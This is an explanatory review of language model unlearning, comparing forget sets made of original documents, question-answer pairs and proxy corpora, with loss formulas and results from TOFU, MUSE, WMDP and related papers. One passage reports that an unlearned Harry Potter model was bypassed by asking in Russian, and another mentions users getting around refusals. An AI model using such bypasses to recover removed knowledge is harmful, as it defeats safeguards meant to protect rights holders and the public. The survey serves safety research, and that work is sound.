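# Documents, question-answer pairs and proxy corpora as forget sets in language model unlearning

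## What is a forget set, and what forms does it take?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on part of its data. For a large language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word), developers usually attempt this by training the finished model a little further. The examples of what the model should lose are called the forget set, and the examples of what it should keep are called the retain set. The model before this extra training is called the target model.

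Text scraped from the web includes private and copyrighted material, and its owners may want it removed. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) links these requests to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and recent copyright lawsuits. A separate motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers already train models to refuse to give such help, but users find ways around the refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even then.

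The clean solution is to delete the unwanted texts and train again from scratch. The resulting model is called the retrained reference, and making one at full scale is too expensive for almost everyone. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of processor time, against about one hour for its unlearning run. So the retrained reference serves mostly as a standard of comparison. A properly unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained reference on any measure.

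An unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the text. Such a model can still guess some answers correctly and assigns the text only a moderately low probability, so unlearning does not require the model to fail every question. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning can overshoot by making a passage abnormally improbable, which reveals that the passage was once in the training data.

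For most large models, even the comparison is impossible because the full training corpus is not public. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, describe the reference as only partly accessible for this reason. Researchers often avoid the problem by teaching the model the knowledge themselves. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, trained one copy of a model on facts about 200 invented authors. They trained another copy on the same facts, except those about the authors to be forgotten, to serve as a small-scale retrained reference.

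### The training objective

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses. Li and colleagues write it with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model drifts on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for that drift. If $\alpha$ is too low, the model may lose ordinary language along with the target, while too high a value may keep it from forgetting much at all. The methods below differ mainly in the forget loss.

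Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set, so the model assigns less and less probability to the text in that set. The loss has no upper limit, and the process can continue until the model produces gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget example as a dispreferred output and pushes its probability below what the target model gave it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the method as a drop-in repair for GA, with this loss for a forget example made of a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$:

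$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the new probability $p_\theta$ has fallen far below the old one, the loss levels off near its lower bound of zero and its gradient shrinks. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound.

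Refusal tuning replaces the answer to each question in the forget set with a refusal. Maini and colleagues trained their models to respond with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. Because a refusal has to respond to a question, this method more or less requires a forget set made of question-answer pairs.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way to a prediction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, credit the method to Li and colleagues and give the full loss:

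$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\big\|h(x_F) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\big\|h(x_R) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x_R)\big\|^2$$

In the forget term, $h(x_F)$ is the activation on forget text at one chosen layer, and training moves it towards a fixed random direction $u$ scaled by $c$. The retain term keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original, frozen model. The formula works with any text, so the forget set doesn't have to contain questions and answers.

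### One fact, three forms

Suppose that a glaciologist called Marta Ellinghaus, who does not exist, grew up in the Danish port of Esbjerg and would like a language model to stop telling people so. The fact might have entered the model through a magazine profile:

> The ferry horn woke the whole street at six. Marta Ellinghaus, who grew up in Esbjerg two doors from the quay, used to say she could tell the weather from its sound, and that she hadn't had a reliable forecast since.

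A forget set of original documents would contain this passage unedited. Only one word of it names the home town, and the rest is ordinary English, a joke and the journalist's phrasing.

A forget set of question-answer pairs would isolate the fact by pairing the question "In which town did Marta Ellinghaus grow up?" with the answer "Marta Ellinghaus grew up in Esbjerg." Someone has to know the fact to write the pair.

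A proxy corpus is what remains when nobody can find the magazine. It might hold a general article like this one:

> Marta Ellinghaus is a Danish glaciologist who studies how meltwater moves beneath the Greenland ice sheet. Her team lowers sensors through boreholes and records the pressure at the bed over several summers.

The proxy article about Ellinghaus does not mention her home town, Esbjerg. Unlearning on it works only if damaging the model's general knowledge of Ellinghaus also damages its knowledge of where she is from. If the request is to forget glaciology as a whole, the proxy might be a textbook chapter that never mentions her.

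Two of the three categories can overlap, because "original documents" describes where a text comes from and "question-answer pairs" describes its format. TOFU is the standard example. Its models learned about the invented authors from question-answer pairs, so those pairs are also the original training data.

### Where the formats come from

Five projects from 2023 and 2024 set the patterns that later work has mostly followed. Four appear above, and the fifth is *RWKU*, a benchmark about famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) supply no forget text with it and propose that the target model generate its own.

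| Project | What the model should lose | Forget set | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter, 2023 (Eldan and Russinovich) | The Harry Potter books | The novels, plus generated discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries | Completion of 300 prompts |
| TOFU, 2024 (Maini and colleagues) | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Question-answer pairs, 20 per author | The same questions |
| MUSE, 2024 (Lee and colleagues) | BBC news articles; the Harry Potter books | The articles; the novels | Passage continuation and open questions |
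| WMDP, 2024 (Li and colleagues) | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Papers from PubMed, a medical literature index; passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code | Multiple-choice questions |
| RWKU, 2024 (Jin and colleagues) | 200 famous people | Text that the target model generates about each person | Fill-in-the-blank and open questions, some of them adversarial |

The WMDP papers and the RWKU texts are both proxy corpora, from very different sources. Eldan and Russinovich's set combines the Harry Potter novels, which make up about two thirds of it (2.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models process), with a million tokens of generated material about them. The researchers had no access to the target model's training data, so they could not check which texts about Harry Potter it contained.

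Comparing two rows of the table cannot, on its own, show the effect of format, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Retain sets range from other invented authors (TOFU) to a Harry Potter fan wiki (the books half of MUSE) to general Wikipedia text (WMDP). Forget sets also vary in size. Lee and colleagues put the TOFU forget data at 0.15 million tokens and their own news set at 0.8 million. The source of the knowledge differs too. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmarks that target what a model absorbed in its original training, such as WMDP and RWKU, from benchmarks that first add the knowledge by fine-tuning and then test whether it can be removed, such as TOFU and MUSE. Knowledge added by fine-tuning allows a comparison with a model that never had it, but it is less like the real problem, where the target is entangled with the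 model's other knowledge.

### What decides the choice

A developer who holds the training corpus, and faces one publisher objecting to one book, can use that book as the forget set. Outsiders rarely have this option. Jin and colleagues note that the training corpora of most open models are unavailable, and that a single piece of knowledge may come from many sources, which makes it hard to find them all. For example, Ellinghaus's home town could appear in the magazine, a conference programme and a forum thread. They add that giving sensitive text to the model a second time risks leaking it. Maini and colleagues count finding a forget set as one of the two major challenges of real-world unlearning, and TOFU avoids this challenge by supplying the forget set.

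It also matters whether the request concerns a text or a fact. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, base this distinction on the law. Copyright protects the exact wording but not the facts, so a model that can discuss a novel without reproducing it may well not infringe. Privacy covers the information however it is phrased. Original documents therefore suit the magazine publisher's complaint about the paragraph with the ferry horn, while question-answer pairs suit Ellinghaus's complaint about Esbjerg. In practice people may want both kinds of forgetting. Lee and colleagues imagine an author who expects a model to lose both the wording of her books and the facts in them.

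Some requests concern a whole domain of knowledge rather than a particular text or fact. Xu and colleagues distinguish instance-level requests, whose targets can be listed (clinical records, statements about a person), from domain-level requests, such as biosecurity, whose targets cannot. No set of question-answer pairs would cover everything a model knows about making pathogens dangerous, and trying to write one would be unwise. Li and colleagues avoided compiling the most sensitive information even for their test, because the list would itself help an attacker, and wrote questions on neighbouring and preparatory knowledge instead. The forget set for a domain is therefore a sample, and the method has to generalise from it. Harry Potter has been treated both ways, by Lee and colleagues as a set of books to delete and by Xu and colleagues as a domain to cover.

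### The form of the test

How researchers unlearn and how they test the result are separate decisions, but inconsistent terminology obscures this. "Forget set" usually means the training material used for unlearning. Some papers, including RWKU, instead use it for the test questions and call the text used for unlearning the "forget corpus".

A passage continuation test checks for verbatim memorization. The tester supplies the opening of a training text ("The ferry horn woke the whole street") and measures how closely the model's next words match the original. MUSE scores the match with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

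Open-ended questions test for knowledge memorization, the ability to convey a text's content in any wording. For MUSE, Lee and colleagues split the news articles and novels into excerpts and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write question-answer pairs for each. They used these pairs only for testing, not for unlearning.

Fill-in-the-blank items resemble both documents and question-answer pairs. Jin and colleagues take sentences from a person's Wikipedia page, remove the key words and ask the model to restore them, as in "Marta Ellinghaus grew up in ____".

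A multiple-choice question would list Esbjerg, Aarhus, Odense and Aalborg as options, and the tester would check which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. WMDP's questions also have four options, so a model with none of the relevant knowledge would score about 25%, the same as blind guessing.

Any of these tests can be used with any forget set, and there is a format mismatch when the two differ in form. WMDP has a mismatch by design, because the model unlearns on papers and passages from code sites but is tested on multiple-choice questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup. TOFU has almost no mismatch, because it uses the same questions for unlearning and testing. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models, so a large share of published results comes from tests that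 match the forget set in form.

The questions in a forget set can also differ from those in the test. Peleg and colleagues build a forget set about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster and ask for the same fact in several ways. A direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Direct and reverse questions are used during unlearning, while indirect ones appear only in the test.

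## How does the form of an example change what unlearning alters?

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. The form of the forget example determines which words count towards that probability. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens, the prediction loss is

$$L_{\text{doc}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. A term is zero when the model is certain of the token, and it grows as the token becomes less expected. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

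$$L_{\text{QA}}(q,a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The question serves only as context. The model reads it, but no term measures how well the model would have predicted it.

Researchers use both losses. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, train models on narrative sentences with the first and on question-answer pairs with the second. According to Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, gradient ascent and NPO typically run on plain text, while refusal tuning uses question-answer pairs. Comparing the two formats can therefore also mean comparing two methods. But gradient ascent can also be used on question-answer pairs, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do with the answer-only loss in *Confess What You Know*.

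### Which words carry the loss

Gradient ascent raises the total loss over a passage's tokens, and the increase can come from any of them. Suppose the magazine profile of Marta Ellinghaus is trimmed to 40 tokens, two of which spell "Esbjerg", and unlearning adds 0.5 to the loss on each of the other 38 tokens but nothing to the loss on those two. The loss on the passage rises by 19, which makes the passage about 180 million times less probable ($e^{19}$). The model will no longer recite it. It has lost the ferry horn, the quay, the journalist's joke and perhaps the habit of mentioning Ellinghaus at that point in a paragraph, but it may still name Esbjerg when asked where she grew up.

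We can count the terms in the loss to see how much of it falls on the fact in each format. The sentence "Marta Ellinghaus grew up in Esbjerg" has 8 tokens if "Ellinghaus" and "Esbjerg" are two tokens each and every other word is one.

| Forget example | Tokens in the loss | Tokens that carry the fact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed magazine passage | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Full-sentence answer | 8 | 2 | 25% |
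| One-word answer, "Esbjerg" | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Proxy article that omits her home town | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Refusal, "I do not know the answer" | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The wording of the answer matters as much here as the choice between a document and a question. A refusal and the proxy article both score zero, but for different reasons. Refusal tuning raises the probability of "I do not know" after the question, and the town's name becomes less likely only because the refusal takes its place.

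Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) give an example from TOFU in *Forget What Comes Next*, in which an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. In their simplified version, the answer has nine tokens, three of which ("florist", "game", "developer") state the facts. After unlearning, the model gets those three wrong and the other six right, so it still predicts two thirds of the answer correctly even though it has lost both facts. The Ellinghaus passage shows the opposite error, in which the text becomes extremely improbable but the fact survives.

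Unlike the count, gradient ascent does not treat every term equally. The slope of one term with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. A token with probability 0.99 therefore contributes a push of 0.01, compared with 0.8 for a token with probability 0.2. At the start of unlearning, the push is weakest on the words to which the model assigns the highest probability, including Esbjerg if the model predicts the town perfectly.

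NPO adds a complication for long texts, because its loss depends on the probability of the whole continuation. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a factor:

$$w = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the continuation becomes less probable, which keeps NPO stable. In the invented case above, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the log-probability of the passage down by 19, the factor is 0.26. The push on "Esbjerg" is therefore about a quarter of its initial strength, even though the probability of that word has not changed. In a question-answer pair, only the few tokens of the answer can lower the factor.

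### How a step on one text changes another

If the proxy article has no term for Esbjerg, unlearning the article can affect that fact only through parameters that the two texts share. A short calculation shows how, and it applies equally to documents and questions.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter of the model, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let $g_F$ be the gradient on the forget set $F$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. One step of gradient ascent changes the parameters $\theta$ to

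$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

Now take any other set of examples $D$, with gradient $g_D$. For a small step, the change in its loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

$$L_D(\theta') - L_D(\theta) \approx \langle g_D,\ \theta' - \theta\rangle = \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If it is positive, unlearning $F$ also makes the model worse on $D$. If it is zero, performance on $D$ is roughly unchanged. If it is negative, the model gets better on $D$, which it was supposed to forget.

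Imagine a model with only two parameters. The gradient on the magazine passage is (1.0, 0.2), the gradient on the question about Ellinghaus's home town is (0.1, 1.0), and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of ascent on the passage has these effects:

$$\text{passage: } 0.1 \times (1.0 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.104$$

$$\text{question: } 0.1 \times (1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 1.0) = 0.03$$

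The loss on the passage rises more than three times as much as the loss on the question. Because an inner product is the same in either order, unlearning on the question instead reverses this, raising the question loss by 0.101 and the passage loss by only 0.03. A publisher who wants the wording removed has as much reason to worry about a forget set of questions as Ellinghaus has about a forget set of magazine pages.

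Unlearning a passage can raise the loss on other texts more than on the target question. Suppose another profile in the same magazine, about a cheesemaker, has the gradient (0.9, 0.1) because it shares the house style. The step on the Ellinghaus passage raises the cheesemaker profile's loss by 0.092, three times the rise on the question that unlearning was meant to suppress.

A retain set enters the same calculation. If each step also lowers the loss on retained examples with gradient $g_R$ and weight $\alpha$, the change becomes

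$$\eta\left(\langle g_F, g_D\rangle - \alpha \langle g_R, g_D\rangle\right)$$

Retained examples that resemble the test questions can therefore cancel part of the forgetting. With $\alpha = 1$ and a retain gradient of (0, 0.2), the rise on the Esbjerg question drops from 0.03 to 0.01. So a fair comparison of forget-set formats has to keep the retain set's format fixed.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real model has billions of parameters. The rule covers one small step, but unlearning takes many, and the gradients change after each one, so an overlap at the start may not last. Kim and colleagues describe the rule as a diagnostic for the direction and relative size of the effects, not a forecast of the whole run. They recompute it at every step and find that questions about facts the model never learned damage retained knowledge the most.

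For a proxy corpus, the effect of unlearning depends entirely on the inner product. An article on Ellinghaus's boreholes contains her name, and the parameters that process her name may also help to produce her home town. A glaciology textbook is less likely to overlap with a question about her home town, though it may overlap a good deal with questions about ice. Reading the texts can suggest which overlaps are likely, but not how large they are.

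### Which activations the text evokes

RMU has to be explained separately because its forget loss contains no probabilities. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that the loss pushes the representation of each token in the forget text towards the random vector, so it treats "the" and "Esbjerg" in the magazine passage the same way.

With question-answer pairs, an experimenter can apply RMU's push to the answer tokens alone, but the target is the same whether the answer is Esbjerg or Aarhus, because the loss doesn't include the probability of the correct answer. The forget text matters through the activations it produces at the chosen layer, and the model fails to answer a later question if that question produces similar activations. A proxy article that never mentions the home town is therefore at no special disadvantage under RMU, provided that it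 activates what the model associates with Ellinghaus.

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Wang and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and varied the forget text while keeping the test questions fixed. The model answered 63.9% of the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. Accuracy fell to 32.3% with the original papers, 31.4% with paraphrases of them and 33.8% with 30% of the tokens masked at random. The model's general knowledge barely differed between these versions. Masking more than about 30% weakened the forgetting. However, when a language model picked out the words most relevant to biosecurity, those words alone worked about as well as the full text.

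Exact wording evidently mattered little. But paraphrasing kept the papers in document form, and the experiment did not include question-answer pairs, so it can't show that switching to that format would matter as little for RMU. Paraphrasing and masking also had little effect on NPO when Wang and colleagues applied it to the Harry Potter novels, even though its loss depends on the particular tokens.

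Unlearning methods that work through activations can damage knowledge meant to be kept if it evokes nearly the same activations as the target. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of these people and keep their majors. The forget set isolated the unwanted fact about as cleanly as possible. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Tuning the layer and the other settings did not close the gap.

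They attribute this to RMU collapsing the activations to a single point. If the activations for the florist and the game developer reach the same vector, the later layers receive the same input for both parents and must produce the same answer. They also ran their own method, PINT, which works on activations too but takes the answers into account. It reduces the statistical dependence between each activation and the token that should follow, without requiring all activations to be the same. With PINT, the majors stayed at 97%. This result comes from PINT's inventors and from one small model with freshly taught facts, and PINT also differs from RMU in the layer it acts on. Still, it suggests that a precise question-answer pair may not produce precise forgetting under every loss.

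### Storing a text and answering questions about it

Experiments on learning show that the gap between reciting a passage and knowing what is in it can be very large. In *Physics of Language Models*, the classic case, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on only these biographies. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whom the models had read about but never been asked about.

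When trained on one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. They answered only 9.7% of questions about the held-out people correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came immediately after the name in the biographies and which the models got right 33% of the time. Accuracy on these questions stayed low even for a model with 682 million parameters trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies.

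Varying the text did. The accuracies below are averages over all six facts for the held-out people.

| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In models trained on single biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time before the word preceding the employer's name, but nearly 100% of the time at that word. The model had tied the employer to the combination of earlier details, such as birthday, city and degree. A question supplies only the name, which was not enough to lead to the employer. In models trained on five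 varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

Mixing questions into the original training data also helped. When the researchers trained a model on a single biography of each person together with questions about half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%. Whether a model could answer questions about the same biographies thus depended on what else was in the training data.

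These models were tiny and their training was unusual. Allen-Zhu and Li report in a later version that other researchers confirmed the findings on Llama-7B, a model with ordinary prior training, and that their own follow-up found similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on single sentences such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and measured the probability of the final element. It averaged 0.95 in the training sentences and 0.47 in paraphrases the model had not seen. Training on three paraphrases raised the second figure to 0.68. Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B behaved similarly. Wu and colleagues measured probabilities in reworded statements, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions and required exact answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues' results still suggest that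 a model already trained on English can carry part of a fact from one wording to another.

These experiments concern learning, so it is a natural inference, but still an inference, that a model will be able to answer questions about a passage's facts after unlearning the passage. The experiments show that training can improve a model's prediction of a passage without enabling it to answer a question about the fact, so training in the opposite direction might worsen that prediction without removing an answer. But the single-biography models could not answer the question to begin with, while a model that needs unlearning usually can, often because the fact appeared in many places in its training data. If that variety has tied the fact to the name, the passage and the question may share more parameters, and unlearning the passage could then affect the answer more than the learning experiments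 suggest.

Wu and colleagues tested part of this directly by unlearning facts from models that had learned them from either one sentence or three paraphrases. They used gradient ascent and a second method, which trains a copy of the model further on the forget text and subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original. Success meant lowering the model's score on unseen paraphrases of the target facts while keeping its score on other facts. The models trained on three paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, though the differences were usually small. This fits the idea that training on varied wordings helps later unlearning extend to new ones, but it does not establish where the facts were stored.

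They also taught the models paragraphs that combined several facts about one person, then tried to remove some of those facts and keep the rest. On their scale, 0.5 means that target facts and retained facts fade at the same rate. Gradient ascent on the original paragraphs scored 0.53 or 0.54 in all three models, so it barely distinguished target facts from retained ones. When they instead tried to remove everything about particular people, so that whole paragraphs could be targeted, the scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.66.

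## What is forgotten when the forget set is the original text?

### The Harry Potter novels as training targets

The best-known early attempt to unlearn a text used the text itself, but not gradient ascent. Eldan and Russinovich kept the Harry Potter novels as the input and changed what the model was trained to predict. They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, which made Potter-specific words more probable. Comparing the copy's predictions with the original model's showed which words depended on the books. They also replaced the books' names and invented terms with ordinary ones and recorded how the original model continued the altered text. They used both results to guess what a model never trained on the novels would predict at each position, then trained the target model to match those guesses.

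After unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". In another completion, Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball, whereas in the original model's version they went to the Gryffindor common room. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that the model had effectively lost the ability to recall Harry Potter content and that its performance on standard benchmarks had barely declined.

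Other researchers soon disputed the reported removal. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) calls it "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got around the unlearning by asking in Russian. The model replied that Harry Potter is a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels, and it could also identify Dumbledore. In English, the released model had forgotten too much. When asked who wrote the series, it answered that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists, according to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024). A model that had never read the novels would probably still have learned from newspapers that they exist.

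*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) repeats Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning experiment on four open models with the same mix of novels and generated discussions, and uses automated adversarial prompts to look for correct references that survive. About a third of the forget set was not original text, which limits what the Harry Potter case can show about forgetting from originals. Eldan and Russinovich also had no model retrained without the forget set to compare with.

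### How MUSE tests the removal of a text

Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing models that had not been trained on the texts, then fine-tuning them on those texts. For the news half of MUSE they used Llama 2 7B, which Meta released before the BBC published the articles. For the books half they used ICLM-7B, whose original training data did not include the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forget and retain texts to produce the target model, and a second copy on the retain texts alone as the retrained reference. The forget set was the unchanged text of the articles (0.8 million tokens) or the novels (1.1 million).

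The passage score measures verbatim memorization and the question score measures knowledge memorization, using the tests described earlier. Each answer had to be a short phrase copied from a 2,048-token excerpt, such as "69%" for the American share of Israel's arms imports, so a question tests only a few words of its excerpt. MUSE's utility score uses the same kind of question about the retain texts, so it measures knowledge of other news stories or of the Harry Potter fan wiki, not general ability.

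The fourth score, privacy leakage, measures whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget texts. Lee and colleagues compare those texts with similar ones that the model never saw, and calculate how often the forget text looks less familiar to the model. This frequency is the AUC. It is close to 0 for the target model, which finds its own training texts far more familiar, and about 0.5 for a model that has seen neither. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with the reference:

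$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A large negative percentage means that the texts still look like training data, and a large positive one means that they look less like it than text the model was never trained on.

Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO alone and with two kinds of retain term. One, labelled "retain training" below, adds ordinary training on retain text. The other, "retain matching", keeps the model's predictions on retain text close to those of the target model. These are the results for news:

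| Model | Passages | Questions | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GA, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA, retain matching | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
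| NPO, retain matching | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

And for the novels:

| Model | Passages | Questions | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| GA, retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| GA, retain matching | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
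| NPO, retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO, retain matching | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |

### Wording and content in the MUSE results

NPO with retain training on the news articles comes closest to the outcome one might fear from a loss on documents, in which the model forgets the text but can still answer questions about it. The model could no longer continue the articles at all, but its score on the forget questions fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. It also lost more on the retain questions (14.7 points) than on the forget questions (9.3 points).

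The documents alone do not explain the result. With the same articles but retain matching instead of retain training, NPO left the passage score at 26.9 and lowered the question score to 49.0. The forget set was the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the retain term and anything else that changed in the optimisation.

On the novels, however, NPO with retain matching brought both the passage score (17.0) and the question score (25.0) close to the reference, so unlearning on original text can remove answers as well as wording. The model also lost a third of its knowledge of the fan wiki, which the reference did not. The two halves of MUSE differ in the base model, in how thoroughly the model had memorized the text and in the form of the retain set, so comparing them can't show why answers about the novels were easier to suppress.

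Lee and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method. It leaves out the swapped names and the final training, and adjusts the probabilities while the model is generating text:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{target}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_{\text{target}})$$

If the target model gives "Hermione" a probability of 0.6 and the reinforced copy gives it 0.9, setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowers the target model's probability to 0.3. On the novels, this adjustment cut the passage score from 99.8 to 18.0 but left the question score at 55.7, barely below its starting value. On the news articles, it reduced the question score to 21.2, well below the reference, and halved utility. The result on the novels looks a lot like the later complaints about the released Harry Potter model, although the full method might have scored differently.

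The amount of unlearning also varied between runs. Lee and colleagues allowed up to ten passes over the forget set and stopped when utility fell below the reference's level. GA and NPO without a retain term destroyed the model after one pass. Taken literally, the stopping rule would have ended every run on the novels after one pass, because the target model's utility started below the reference's. Yet the runs with retain matching continued for four or five passes. These different stopping points may explain part of the gap between the two retain terms on the novels.

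Utility fell as Lee and colleagues increased the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. It also tended to fall when they split the larger set into four parts and unlearned them one after another, as a developer would if four publishers complained at different times.

Lee and colleagues presented MUSE at the ICLR conference in 2025, and others have since used its texts. That same year, Wang and colleagues found that NPO works about as well on paraphrased or partly masked novels as on the originals. Newer scores are hard to compare with those in the tables above. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) say in *OpenUnlearning* that inconsistent metrics hinder comparison between unlearning papers, and they built a shared framework in response. A new method's score is most informative when compared with GA and NPO scores from the same paper.

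### Why zero is the wrong target

The retrained reference model was never trained on the forget texts, but it scored 33.1 on questions about the news articles and 28.9 on questions about the novels. Some of this comes from the scoring, which gives partial credit for shared words, so a fluent but wrong continuation of a novel still gets credit for words like "the" and "said" in roughly the right order. Some answers can be guessed from the question. The reference model for the novels was also trained on the fan wiki, which describes the same characters and spells.

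A question score of zero therefore means that the model does worse than one that never saw the text. GA and NPO without a retain term scored zero on everything, including the questions the model was supposed to keep answering. Lee and colleagues describe scores below the reference as exceptionally good performance on memorization, though they define unlearning as matching the reference. On the novels, NPO with retain matching came much closer to the reference, scoring 2.7 points above it on passages and 3.9 below it on questions.

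The privacy leakage score should be close to zero, and a large value of either sign is a failure. NPO with retain training moved the news score from −99.8 to 105.8, so the articles went from too familiar to too unfamiliar. GA alone came closest to zero on the news articles, at 5.2, just outside the tolerance of 5 that Lee and colleagues allow. This does little to recommend GA, because a model that predicts all text badly can barely distinguish one article from another.

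### The training text against a new wording

MUSE always unlearns with the exact training text, so it can't show whether the exact wording matters. Wu and colleagues tested this in the June 2025 preprint of their paper. Their main dataset has 862 facts about 100 invented people. They taught a model these facts, then unlearned some of the facts using either the exact training text, one reworded sentence per fact, or three reworded sentences per fact.

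They then tested the model both on the training text and on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. For each combination, they ran the unlearning at a range of strengths (up to 75 steps of gradient ascent) and recorded how much target and retained knowledge remained, each as a share of its starting level. The trade-off score is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. A score of 1 would mean that the target facts are lost before any retained facts are, and 0.5 means that both are lost at the same rate.

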